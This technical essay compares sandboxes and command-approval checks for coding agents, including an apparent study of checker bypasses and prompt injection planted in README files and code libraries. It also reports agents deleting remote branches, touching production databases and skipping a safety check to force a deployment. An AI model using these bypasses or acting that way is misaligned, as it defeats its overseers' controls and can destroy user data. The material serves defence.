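According to ArchWiki, an unsuitable Firejail profile can cause anything from simple error messages to hangs and random crashes. A person who has just changed the profile will suspect it, but a model that sees only a crash may start rewriting code that isn't at fault, unless the harness tells it about the sandbox, as Codex does.

Developer tools are especially prone to this. Many people install Node.js with a version manager that keeps it in the home directory, where the profile above would hide `npm` itself. The developer would have to whitelist that directory too and should make it read-only. Tests that drive a browser are harder to accommodate, because Chromium sets up its own sandbox. ai-jail runs Chromium with that inner sandbox switched off because it doesn't work reliably inside bubblewrap. Firejail can also apply extra rules through AppArmor, another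 Linux access-control system. Those rules forbid running programs from the home directory, which is sensible for a browser but seriously obstructs web projects, because their tools are usually in the project directory. ArchWiki reports that some programs hang when they try to move into the background, and that no setting fixes it.

Firejail's `--build` option runs a program in a very relaxed sandbox and generates an allowlist profile from the run. According to the manual, the result may be incomplete and insecure. One test run also touches only some of the files that an agent's later commands will need. Because the code runs with few restrictions during the test, the developer should use `--build` only with code she already trusts.

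A tight sandbox can also lose work without any error. In ai-jail's default mode, only the project directory is sure to persist. If an agent clones a library into the home directory or creates a new project next to the current one, every command succeeds, but the files vanish when the session ends. According to ai-jail's documentation, the agent can't detect this from inside because the file system looks writable. A stricter mode, `--private-home`, also hides the agent's own settings, so the agent starts logged out. One user reported this as a bug, and the documentation now says that the behavior is intended and that users can explicitly grant access to the agent's directories.

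The Firejail profile above has the same effect, but after every command. A library that the agent clones into the home directory is gone by the next one, as is a scratch file in `/tmp`. The agent at least finds out immediately and can put its files in `shop` instead. If the developer made the home directory read-only and `shop` writable, a misplaced write would fail with an error, which would be clearer still, but tools that keep a cache in the home directory would fail too.

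Firejail's developers recently restored compatibility with some programs by removing an inner sandbox. A widely used image library had begun to run its image loaders under bubblewrap, and programs such as Firefox and GIMP crashed when they used the library inside Firejail. The Firejail home page describes version 0.9.78, from January 2026, as an emergency release. Firejail now replaces bubblewrap inside its sandboxes with a dummy program that just runs the requested command, so the image loaders work again but lack the isolation bubblewrap was meant to provide.

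This matters to anyone who wants an outer sandbox around the agent and a tighter one around each command. If the developer ran Claude Code inside Firejail, its per-command sandbox would call the dummy, and its commands could run with all the permissions of the outer profile. The option `--allow-bwrap` turns the replacement off, but bubblewrap has to create namespaces and mount file systems, and the profile above forbids both. She would have to loosen the outer sandbox before the inner one could start.

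## Other operating-system sandboxes and what coding agents use

The best-known coding agents don't use Firejail. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agent harnesses in their July 2026 versions and doesn't list Firejail among their sandboxes. Four of the eleven can use bubblewrap, the launcher that Firejail replaces with a dummy inside its own sandboxes. Both launchers need Linux. On Macs, the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use Seatbelt. Linux also offers Landlock, which works without a launcher and which the research tool Sandlock builds on.

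### bubblewrap

Unlike Firejail, bubblewrap has no profiles. It starts from an empty file system, and the caller has to list everything the command should see. A rough counterpart to the web shop's Firejail profile could look like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
      --tmpfs "$HOME" --bind "$HOME/shop" "$HOME/shop" \
      --ro-bind "$HOME/shop/.git" "$HOME/shop/.git" \
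      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      -- sh -c "npm test"
```

bubblewrap carries out the file options in order. `--ro-bind / /` shows the machine's whole file system but makes it read-only. `--tmpfs "$HOME"` covers the home directory with an empty temporary one, `--bind` brings back `shop` with write access, and the next line makes the project's history read-only. If `--tmpfs "$HOME"` came last, it would cover `shop` as well. The `--unshare` options create new user, process and network namespaces.

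A reviewer can read the whole policy in one command, without looking for included files or a profile that matches the program's name. But bubblewrap doesn't add protections that the caller forgot. Without `--unshare-net`, the tests would have full network access. Bubblewrap also has no default list of blocked system calls, so the caller has to supply a finished seccomp filter, which the command above doesn't do. A read-only mount doesn't stop a program from connecting to a service's socket, so if the developer's account may use Docker, her tests could still reach Docker's control socket.

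bubblewrap can treat each path differently, but it can only turn the network on or off. It can't allow the npm registry and refuse everything else. Claude Code adds such rules from outside. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the only way out of its sandbox is a socket to a proxy, which decides which domains a command may reach.

### Landlock

With Landlock, a process restricts itself by giving the kernel a set of rules. From then on, the kernel applies them to that process and everything it starts. The process can add restrictions later but can't remove any. A harness can set the rules in the child process, between `fork` and `execve`, so that the model's command starts with them already in force.

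Landlock restricts access to files without giving the command its own view of the file system. The SSH key stays where it is, but opening it fails with a permission error. A write to a forbidden location also fails immediately, instead of disappearing later as it does under the Firejail profile.

Landlock's rules grant access, such as reading or writing, to whole directory trees. Newer kernels can also restrict TCP ports, signals to other processes and one type of local socket. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, point out that Landlock doesn't cover UDP or ICMP. It also can't distinguish between hosts, so a rule that opens port 443 for the npm registry opens it for every other server. Making exceptions inside a directory is also awkward. In Linux 6.12, the oldest version that Sandlock supports, a rule that makes `shop` writable also makes the `.git` directory inside it writable, and another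 rule in the same set can't make `.git` read-only again.

### Seatbelt

With Seatbelt, the macOS kernel checks a process's operations against a profile of allow and deny rules. A harness passes the profile to Apple's `sandbox-exec` program, which starts the command. As with Landlock, forbidden files stay at their usual paths, but attempts to open them fail.

Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes six built-in Seatbelt profiles for Gemini CLI, the company's command-line coding agent. They combine three levels of strictness with either an open network or a proxy. The default, `permissive-open`, limits writing to the project directory but allows broad reading and network access. It would stop a command from deleting a directory outside the project, but a command could still read the user's SSH key and send it away. `strict-proxied` also restricts reading and sends traffic through a proxy,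 which is used, as in Claude Code, to allow or block individual domains.

Neither Seatbelt nor Landlock gives a command its own network. If two test runs on a Mac both start a server on the same port, the second one fails. Firejail and bubblewrap can avoid this conflict by giving each run its own loopback interface.

### What "runs without root" means

A developer can use all these sandboxes from an ordinary account, but they differ in whether the sandbox program itself needs administrator rights. Firejail runs with those rights while it sets up the sandbox. bubblewrap instead normally uses a user namespace, which recent versions of Ubuntu block by default.

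An administrator then has to make an exception. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the sandbox in Codex, gives a command that turns the restriction off for every program on the machine. Anthropic instead has users install a short AppArmor profile that exempts only `bwrap`, bubblewrap's executable, and not the commands it runs. Anthropic's solution seems better, since only one program needs the exception. Bubblewrap can also be installed as a setuid-root program, which gives it the same kind of privilege as Firejail. However, Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, requires a non-setuid `bwrap`.

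Landlock requires a kernel that supports it and a process that gives up the ability to gain privileges, but it doesn't require administrator rights or a user namespace. Seatbelt comes installed with macOS.

### What the coding agents use

The table combines Barbaste and colleagues' findings with the companies' documentation. For Claude Code, they worked from a snapshot of the source code that had circulated publicly, but Anthropic's guide matches their findings on the main points.

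| Agent | Linux | macOS | Windows | On by default? | Network under the default policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | bubblewrap, with Landlock as an older fallback | Seatbelt | Processes with reduced rights | Yes | Off |
| Gemini CLI | Docker, Podman, gVisor or LXC; also bubblewrap, according to Barbaste and colleagues | Seatbelt, Docker or Podman | Processes with reduced rights | No, for the sandbox around the whole agent | Open in the default Seatbelt profile |
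| Claude Code | bubblewrap | Seatbelt | None, except through the Linux environment WSL2 | No | Only domains the user approves |

Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode. Network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on themselves, usually with the `/sandbox` command. Gemini CLI users also have to turn it on, with a command-line flag, an environment variable or a setting.

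Gemini CLI can also sandbox individual tools instead of the whole agent. Google's guide explains how to turn this off, which suggests that at least some versions have it on by default. Gemini CLI may use bubblewrap for this, since the guide doesn't list bubblewrap among the methods for sandboxing the whole agent. On Windows, the sandbox marks the files it needs to write as low-integrity, and they keep that mark after the session ends.

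Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers would lose access to Gemini CLI on June 18, 2026. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that organizations with Gemini Code Assist Standard or Enterprise licences and users with paid API keys keep their access.

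In November 2025, Codex's Linux sandbox used Landlock to restrict file access and a seccomp filter to block the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). By July 2026 it used bubblewrap, and Landlock remained only behind a feature flag. Bubblewrap lets Codex make `.git` and its own configuration directories read-only inside a writable workspace, which is difficult with Landlock alone. Codex runs the first `bwrap` it finds on the system's search path and falls back on a bundled copy. If the developer started Codex inside a recent version of Firejail, that first `bwrap` could be Firejail's dummy.

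By default, all three products protect files from changes much better than from reading. Codex mounts the whole file system read-only, and Claude Code and Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile also allow broad reading. The developer's SSH key is therefore readable unless she blocks it, for instance by setting its path to `none` in a Codex permission profile. In its 2025 post, Anthropic promised that even a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal a user's SSH keys. Under the default settings, that promise depends on the network rules, because the file rules allow Claude Code to read the key.

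The policy also needs protection. Codex and Claude Code prevent sandboxed commands from changing the agent's settings. Gemini CLI can load a custom Seatbelt profile from the project's `.gemini` directory, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. If commands can write to that directory, they could loosen the policy for the next session.

Five of the eleven harnesses have no built-in sandbox: Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw. OpenCode is among the larger systems, at about 578,000 lines of code, so small size doesn't explain the omission. Pi's developers left a sandbox out on purpose, arguing that a partial one inside the agent's process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The previous sections partly support this worry, but users who know they have no sandbox still have to find one. Pi offers Anthropic's sandbox runtime and a small virtual machine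 as optional extensions.

### Sandlock and decisions at run time

The policies described so far are all fixed before the command starts, which is a problem when a command has stages that need different permissions. In `npm install && npm test`, for example, the installation needs to reach the npm registry and write to `node_modules`, while the tests need to do neither. If a sandbox prefix wraps the whole command, the developer has to give the tests the same permissions as the installation.

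Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, an open-source sandbox of about 7,000 lines of Rust. It sends fixed rules to the kernel and leaves decisions that depend on runtime values to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. Landlock limits which directories can be read or written, and a seccomp filter blocks system calls that are never acceptable. The supervisor checks details such as the destination of a connection or the arguments of a new program. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock blocks the operation. It will not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, because they lack some of the Landlock features it needs.

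Sandlock forks a child process, which applies the Landlock rules to itself and then installs the seccomp filter. The child waits until the supervisor is ready, then starts the model's command. Most system calls go straight to the kernel. When a call needs a decision, the filter pauses the caller and notifies the supervisor.

The developer can attach her own function, written in Rust or Python, to the supervisor. For the web shop, the function could cut off the network for the rest of the command once the test runner starts. The kernel and the supervisor enforce the restriction, but the function has to detect when to apply it. Wang and Zheng warn that a hostile program can rename or reimplement a tool, so a malicious installation script could do its work with network access before anything that looks like a test runner starts. The function is useful for removing permissions that benign code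 no longer needs, but the initial policy has to be safe even if the code is malicious.

Sandlock can also split a task into stages, each with its own policy, and connect them with pipes. One stage might read customer data without network access, while another has network access but can't read the data directory. An attacker who takes over the second stage still can't open the customer files, but does receive whatever the first stage sends through the pipe, and Sandlock doesn't check that content.

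### Why a check can race with its use

Unlike a seccomp filter, a supervisor can follow a pointer into the program's memory and read a destination address there. But the program can change that memory after the supervisor reads it, which creates a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Suppose the test code asks to connect to the npm registry. The supervisor reads the address, finds it on the list and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the address again. If another thread has changed it in the meantime, the kernel connects to a server the supervisor never approved.

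Sandlock avoids the race for network connections by never letting the original call continue. The supervisor duplicates the program's socket and copies the address once. It checks that copy and uses it to make the connection itself, so later changes to the program's memory have no effect. It also confirms around each read that the request still belongs to a live process, so it doesn't act on memory from a process that has since replaced the caller.

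Sandlock leaves ordinary file permission decisions to Landlock. The kernel checks the file it is actually opening, so no earlier check can become outdated. The developer's function never receives path names, although it can add path restrictions for the rest of the run.

Starting a program is harder, because `execve` has to replace the program inside the calling process and the supervisor can't do that from outside. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could change the caller's memory, reads the arguments and then lets the call continue. To keep track of which ones to freeze, it also has to register each new process before that process runs any code. If Linux's security settings forbid this kind of control over other processes, Sandlock refuses the call. The tracking slows process creation, and Sandlock can create processes about 30% faster without the developer's function.

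### Reviewing changes before keeping them

Sandlock's copy-on-write workspace can make damage inside `shop` reversible, including the deletion that the Firejail profile allowed. The supervisor redirects changes to a separate directory and leaves the original files unchanged. When the command reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original otherwise. When it lists a directory, the supervisor combines both sets of files into one listing.

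When the command ends, Sandlock can merge the changes into `shop`, discard them or set them aside for inspection. A dry run shows the changes without applying them. If the clean-up script deleted the source code, the developer could discard the changes and keep her uncommitted work, as long as she noticed the problem before merging.

By default, this redirection involves the supervisor in each relevant file operation. Sandlock can also use BranchFS, a separate copy-on-write file system that avoids this step and can limit how much the command writes. Neither version can undo network effects, such as uploading a file or emptying a remote database. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back outgoing web requests until the host program accepts the results, but they leave this for future work.

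### How fast and how well tested Sandlock is

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a machine with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory. In the median of 20 runs, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds, about 5 of which Sandlock added at startup. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. Running 300 such commands would take about two seconds with Sandlock and nearly 80 with Docker, if the harness started a new container each time. Keeping one container running can avoid much of Docker's delay.

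Once a program is running, the fixed rules barely slow it down. The Redis database handled about as many requests under Sandlock as without it, while Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. Network messages that go through the supervisor are slower. A short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but this delay is negligible compared with a model request, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Wang and Zheng give no timings for the copy-on-write workspace, where installing a package with many small files could involve the supervisor far more often.

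Their comparison table also lists start-up times for other tools, with a single figure of about 30 milliseconds for both Firejail and bubblewrap. That figure isn't among their reported measurements, and it is odd for two such different launchers to share one value. Even if the figure is right, starting 300 commands would take only about nine seconds in total, so speed is a weak reason to prefer Sandlock to either.

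The evidence that Sandlock enforces its policies is limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories, connecting to an unlisted host and exceeding a limit on processes, and all had the intended result. But these checks covered ordinary cases, and none tried to exploit the race condition that much of the design is meant to prevent. The design also assumes that the kernel and the supervisor contain no exploitable faults. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for mutually hostile users on one machine.

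Wang and Zheng also claim that Firejail and bubblewrap have no host-level network rules. This is true of bubblewrap but too broad for Firejail. According to Firejail's manual, its firewall can filter by address and port, though not by host name or individual web request. Sandlock accepts host names, but it looks up their addresses once at the start and then enforces those addresses. This prevents an attacker from later redirecting an approved name to another server. But if several sites share an address, approving one can also allow access to the others. Sandlock can distinguish them by inspecting web requests, but for encrypted traffic the sandboxed program must trust a certificate from Sandlock's proxy.

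## Approving a command and confining it

Firejail is a prefix because it stands in front of a command. In the settings of coding agents, "prefix" usually means the first few words of the command itself, which the user can approve in advance. The developer might use both kinds for the web shop's tests:

```
firejail --profile=/etc/firejail/shop.profile -- sh -c "npm test"

prefix_rule(pattern = ["npm", "test"], decision = "allow")
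```

The first line starts the tests inside a Firejail sandbox. The second is a Codex rule, in the format described in OpenAI's *Rules*, that approves any command beginning with `npm test`. The rule checks only the command's text and does not restrict the processes that the command starts. Firejail limits what those processes can do, regardless of how the command is worded. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) also separates the layer that decides whether a tool call may run from the layer that limits what it can reach.

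The rule also protects less than it seems to, because the developer has approved only the two words of the command, and the agent can edit `package.json` to change what they do.

The harness, not the model, enforces Claude Code's permission rules, which use wildcards, as in `Bash(npm run *)`. If the user picks "Yes, don't ask again" in the approval dialog, Claude Code writes such a rule. A space before the wildcard can change which commands the rule matches. According to Anthropic, `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, while `Bash(ls*)` matches both.

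### Three readings of one command

Three programs interpret a command before it has any effect. The harness's checker splits the text into commands and compares them with the rules. If the checker approves, the harness passes the original text to a shell, which splits it again in its own way. Each program that the shell starts then interprets its own arguments. The approval matches what the user intended only if all three interpret the command the same way.

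Shell syntax makes this difficult because quotation marks, variables and embedded commands can all change where one command ends and the next begins. A checker may find one command where the shell runs two. If a line contains only plain words joined by `;`, `|`, `&&` or `||`, Codex splits it, checks each command separately and applies the strictest result. For `npm test; npm run clean`, the rule above would approve only the first command, so it wouldn't approve the whole line. If the line contains a redirection such as `> results.txt`, a variable or a wildcard, Codex treats the entire line as one call to `bash`, which a rule for `npm test` doesn't match.

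Joshi generalizes this caution into a requirement that a harness ask for approval before running a command unless it parses the command exactly as the shell will. His own harness, Crewroom, doesn't meet this requirement.

Even if a command is parsed perfectly, a rule that compares only the program's name approves every use of that program. Some standard programs for inspecting files can also write files or start other programs, depending on their arguments and settings.

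The security company Adversa AI tested such text filters in 11 open-source agents and got past them in 10, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Only Continue, a coding agent with a more elaborate checker, blocked every attempt.

### What ParseGap measured

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared what the command checkers of eight coding agents approved with what the shell did. The agents were Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code. Li gave each unmodified checker a command and ran the same command through Bash in a container without network access. Monitoring tools recorded every program that started and every lasting change to files in the workspace and in selected places outside it. Li counted a violation when a checker approved a command whose recorded effects broke the policy. The main policy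 permitted only reading, with a list of standard inspection programs and a few read-only Git commands.

Li studied unwanted changes and unwanted programs but excluded data theft, so a command that only read the developer's SSH key wouldn't count.

The tests found 17 root causes. Seven were parsing errors, one was applying rules in the wrong order, and five involved arguments, environment settings or redirections. Two concerned the sandbox or a built-in danger check. The last two were default settings that let an agent run commands without asking when nobody is at the keyboard. One parsing error, in a library that two of the agents share, hid a second command from both checkers, so even a rule forbidding that command had no effect.

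Good parsing clearly helps with shell syntax, but much less with arguments. On 405 cases built from shell syntax, checkers wrongly approved between 1.5% and 56%. Li also built 55 cases that use only programs on the policy's list, and every checker wrongly approved some of them, from 9 for Continue, the one agent that passed Adversa's tests, to 47 for the worst agent. Codex wrongly approved 3% of the syntax cases but 39 of these 55. Another agent has handwritten checks for 15 individual programs and still approved 20 cases. Its developers had the same difficulty as anyone who writes a file denylist.

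Li also counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approvals. OpenClaw accounts for 113 of them, and ten other agents account for the remaining 58. The counts depend partly on how hard people looked at each product, so they are poor evidence for ranking the products, but they do show that developers keep finding new bypasses.

Li tested whether these gaps matter with a model in control by running all eight agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All 16 agent-model pairs produced effects that broke the policy. In 14 of them, Li had configured rules meant to prevent such effects. The other two pairs involved Continue, whose default for unattended runs allows shell commands in general.

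With restriction rules in place, 32 of 33 attempts succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek. This difference is weak evidence about the checkers, because in most of DeepSeek's failed attempts the model never requested a shell command.

Li's prompts asked for the commands directly, so these trials show that the checks can fail but don't measure how often they fail in ordinary work. A smaller trial hid the instructions in a project's README file, which is closer to a real attack. Across two agents, the attack succeeded in all nine attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna and in three of nine with DeepSeek.

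### The allow rule that switches off the sandbox

A sandbox should make many of these errors harmless, because the kernel can refuse a write even after a checker has approved the command. Codex's read-only sandbox did exactly that until Li added allow rules for the inspection programs:

| Test cases | Changed files with the sandbox alone | Ran without the sandbox once allow rules matched |
|---|---|---|
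| 33 attacks from earlier advisories | 0 | 7 |
| 55 unusual uses of standard programs | 0 | 39 |
| 28 changes to files in the workspace | 0 | 15 |

If the rules approve every part of a command, Codex starts it without a sandbox, even if the user selected read-only mode. Li derived the last column from the checker's decisions and then tried ten such commands in live sessions. All ten had the forbidden effect, and Codex ran none of them in bubblewrap. The zeros cover only lasting changes to files, not reading secrets.

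OpenAI documents the switch-off that Li classifies as a defect. In its guide, the decision `allow` means "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting." The rules exist because some useful commands can't work inside the sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows two rules for the company's own engineers, one for viewing pull requests on GitHub and one for inspecting a Kubernetes cluster. Both tasks need a network connection and the engineer's credentials, which is why the rules let them run outside the sandbox.

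The behaviour is dangerous for commands that would have worked inside the sandbox. Suppose the developer adds the rule for `npm test` to avoid a prompt. Her test code now runs outside the sandbox with all her permissions. Without the rule, Codex would have run the tests in the sandbox, normally without asking.

She might not write the rule herself. When a user adds a command to the allow list from Codex's interface, Codex saves the rule for later sessions. Codex may also propose a rule when it asks to run something outside the sandbox, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposed prefix carefully. Either way, the command then works, but the harness has skipped the launch that the sandbox's guarantee depends on.

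Claude Code connects the two layers the other way round. In what Anthropic calls auto-allow mode, a shell command runs without a prompt because it runs in the sandbox. Rules that deny a command still apply, and a command that can't run in the sandbox goes through the usual approval process. This seems the better design, because agreeing to run a command doesn't mean agreeing to let it reach the user's whole home directory.

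Codex users can get much of the same benefit by reserving allow rules for commands that have to leave the sandbox. If a command only needs to write to a second directory, OpenAI suggests adding it to the sandbox's writable directories, so the command still runs inside the sandbox.

### ShellPlan and the cost of refusing more

Li's proposed remedy, ShellPlan, translates a command once into a plan that lists the programs, their arguments and any redirections. It checks this plan and then starts the programs itself through `execve`, so no shell interprets the command separately. ShellPlan can parse only part of Bash's language and refers everything else to the user.

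For 20 standard utilities and Git subcommands, ShellPlan allows only listed options and forms of argument. It uses these allowlists instead of the handwritten denylists that failed in the tests. An early version that had the single reading but not the allowlists approved 32 of the 55 cases with unusual arguments. ShellPlan also checks a repository's Git settings before running Git, because they can name programs for Git to start. It never changes the operating system's sandbox.

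Li proves that ShellPlan starts only programs from the approved plan, apart from a few fixed checks of its own. Li also proves a limit on which files those programs can write, but this proof assumes that the 20 listed commands behave as described and that the programs and settings outside the workspace are trustworthy.

The second proof doesn't cover test runners because they execute project code. When Li replayed recorded agent sessions under a policy that allowed a Python test runner, 44 of 398 approved commands had effects that the policy otherwise forbade, and all 44 were test runs. For the web shop, ShellPlan could make sure that `npm test` starts `npm` with the argument `test`. It couldn't limit what the tests do, so the developer would still need a sandbox.

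ShellPlan approved none of the 4,174 attack cases in Li's collection. Li then compared it with other checks in a benchmark with ten models, where each model tried nine attack tasks and ten legitimate ones:

| Check before each command | Successful attacks, of 90 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
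| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

ShellPlan mainly hindered weaker models. Six frontier models completed all 36 standard programming tasks under it, as they did without any check. Four smaller models completed only 18 of their 40 legitimate tasks, down from 33. Stronger models could usually rewrite a refused command in a simpler form, while smaller ones got stuck more often. The benchmark is harsh in that 40 of the 100 legitimate tasks were deliberately written to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support.

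ShellPlan refused harmless commands more often in recorded sessions, which better represent ordinary use. It approved only 343 of 564 harmless read-only steps, or 61%. In the sessions from OpenHands, another coding agent, it approved none of 108, because every command began by changing directory with `cd`. The benchmark had no user who could approve a refused command. With the developer at her desk, each refusal would become another prompt. By Li's count, supporting `cd` and one missing utility would remove about 90% of the refusals in the recorded sessions.

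The perfect security score also calls for caution because Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and many of the 4,174 cases are generated variations on the same patterns. Two audits of earlier versions found 14 security flaws, which Li corrected before the final tests. A third audit found that ShellPlan could still write to Git's metadata if the policy allowed changes to the workspace. The results are stronger evidence for ShellPlan's design than for its implementation.

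### Fixes and vendors' replies

Li reported the new defects to the vendors and the maintainers of the shared parser on 22 November 2026, and is withholding the details until 20 February 2027. The preprint doesn't mention any replies or fixes. Two of the eight products, Roo Code and Continue, are unlikely to be fixed because their maintainers had already archived the projects. Fixing Codex would require OpenAI to change a feature that it documents as intended, so it may not regard the switch-off as a flaw.

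Vendors did fix most of the similar defects that became public a month earlier. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five advisories from 13 to 16 October 2026, for four coding agents and one toolkit for building agents. In each case, the software checked something other than what it then ran. Updates were available for all but Roo Code.

Such updates close one gap at a time. One of the October advisories concerned a way to hide a command in Mistral Vibe that version 2.25.4 had fixed. Li found another in version 3.1.4.

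### Harm that a sandbox permits

Approvals are still useful because a sandbox grants access in advance, whatever the agent then uses it for. If the developer lets her agent push code to a hosting site, the network policy also lets it delete branches there. Someone reviewing each command can reject the deletion.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the remote server. Another agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a production database. When a safety check stopped a deployment, another agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Each action may use a connection and credentials that the agent legitimately has, so tighter file rules wouldn't help.

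Prefix rules are also weak against this kind of harm, because the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. A person can take the destination into account, and a model can too, to some extent.

In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier model judges each shell command and most other consequential actions. It is instructed to consider an action's real effects instead of its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier also examines the script. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

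The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The sample is small, but this error matters because a sandbox can't work out what the user agreed to.

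Even this kind of check needs a model designed to detect the right harm. Codex's built-in danger check rated 27 of Li's 28 workspace changes as safe to run without asking. In Li's test of the mode that allows writing to the workspace, the sandbox protected Git's metadata but permitted all 20 changes to ordinary files, as its policy specified, so nothing would have stopped an agent from deleting the web shop's source code.

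### Approval fatigue

The main objection to asking a person for approval is that people stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse when they pay attention.

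In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and at some point each was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a new default in its own product. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue. Approval prompts can also mislead an attentive user. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes a case in which the approval box named one file and the agent changed another.

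A sandbox can reduce the number of decisions users have to make. In its October 2025 post on sandboxing, Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use but didn't explain how it measured this. Part of the reduction is automatic, because commands inside the sandbox no longer need approval. The experiment makes it plausible that users read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure this. The remaining prompts are also more likely to concern something that the sandbox can't contain.

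Users without a sandbox find other ways to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules approved every use of an interpreter such as Python or Node.js, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

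In Codex, a developer who is tired of prompts may permanently approve a broad command prefix, and Codex will then run every matching command outside the sandbox. Fatigue therefore weakens the human check and then the kernel's restrictions too.

Automatic approval spares users the fatigue of reviewing every command, but an attacker can deceive the model that approves the commands. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that instructions hidden in a code library could make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's program in their automatic approval modes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

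## Network access and credentials

The web shop's Firejail profile turns the network off, so the agent can't install a package, push a commit or upload a test report. If the developer allows any of these, she relies on the connection being used only for what she intended.

A sandbox needs both file rules and network rules, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, another page of Claude Code's documentation. If the network is open, a command can send out any secret it can read. If the network is closed but writing is unrestricted, a command can alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with network access. Either kind of rule can also limit the harm from a gap in the other. For example, a token forgotten in the workspace does less harm if commands can't reach the network.

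### Three network settings

The developer can turn the network off for commands, as Codex does by default, or leave it fully open. The model works either way, because the harness contacts it from outside the sandbox.

An egress proxy, which carries the sandbox's outgoing traffic, is a compromise between blocking the network and leaving it open. When an agent runs `npm install` under Claude Code on Linux, npm sends the proxy a request to connect to the npm registry. The proxy checks the registry's hostname against its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the hostname is on the allowed list, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. A program that doesn't use the proxy can't connect.

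If a domain is on neither list, Claude Code asks the developer, who can refuse the connection, allow it once or allow the domain permanently. Nobody can answer in an unattended run. An organisation can also have Claude Code block unlisted domains without asking.

Permanent approvals accumulate, and Docker warns that a policy of refusing everything except a long list is closer to allowing everything than it looks, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese report on Docker's series about agent failures. Docker's own product, Docker Sandboxes, runs coding agents in microVMs.

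### What a hostname leaves out

npm encrypts its traffic to the registry, and Claude Code's built-in proxy passes it on without decrypting it. The proxy therefore knows which host npm asked for, but not which page, which account or what data. If the developer allows `github.com`, a library download and an upload of her `.env` file look the same to the proxy.

The name also comes from the program in the sandbox and may be false. Anthropic warns that code may be able to use an allowed name to reach a host that isn't on the list. Some traffic may also bypass the list. The vulnerability report *CVE-2026-12039* (OSV, 2026) describes a version of Docker Sandboxes that applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to the lookups that turn names into addresses.

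To check the content, the developer needs a proxy that decrypts each request, reads it and forwards it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate, as they do when Sandlock inspects web requests. Programs that use their own list of trusted certificates may still refuse to connect. The proxy can also read every password and token that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Claude Code lets users replace its built-in proxy with one of this kind.

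Even then, somebody has to write the rule that separates a permissible upload from a leak.

### Secrets sent to an approved service

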